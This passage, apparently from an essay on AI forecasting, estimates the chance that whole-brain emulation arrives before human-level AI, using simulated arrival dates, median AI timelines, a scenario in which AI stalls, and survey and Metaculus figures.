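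The comparison is more realistic if it uses the spread of dates from Sandberg's simulation. If emulation arrives in t years, it is first only if AI hasn't arrived by then, which has a probability of 2<sup>−t/m<sub>AI</sub></sup>, where m<sub>AI</sub> is the median number of years until AI. With a six-year median, emulation has a 20% chance of being first if it arrives in 2040, but only about 1% if it arrives in 2064. Averaging roughly over Sandberg's dates reduces emulation's overall chance from 14% to about 4%. With a 24-year median, it falls only from 39% to about 34%, because emulation has more time to arrive before AI.

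A constant chance may be unfair to emulation in another way, since AI could stall. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from an argument by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that human-level AI is likely to come this decade or take much longer. Companies have been multiplying the computing power behind AI at a rate they can't sustain for long. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI stalls for the rest of the century. Emulation arrives by 2100 in roughly nine-tenths of Sandberg's successful runs, so its total chance of coming first is about

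0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90% ≈ 13%.

Most of that 13% comes from futures in which AI stalls, not from emulation getting ahead of fast-moving AI.

All of these percentages assume that emulation is possible. The median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that an emulation could be built from a preserved brain. If the chance that emulation is possible at all were also 40%, the 4% would fall to less than 2% and the 13% to about 5%. The chance may be higher than that, because recordings from living brains could supply information that a preserved brain lacks. In October 2025, the 434 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016) gave emulation a 1% chance of being first, which is lower than most of these estimates. However, the question runs only to 2060, so it leaves out the later decades, when a long stall in AI would help emulation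 most.
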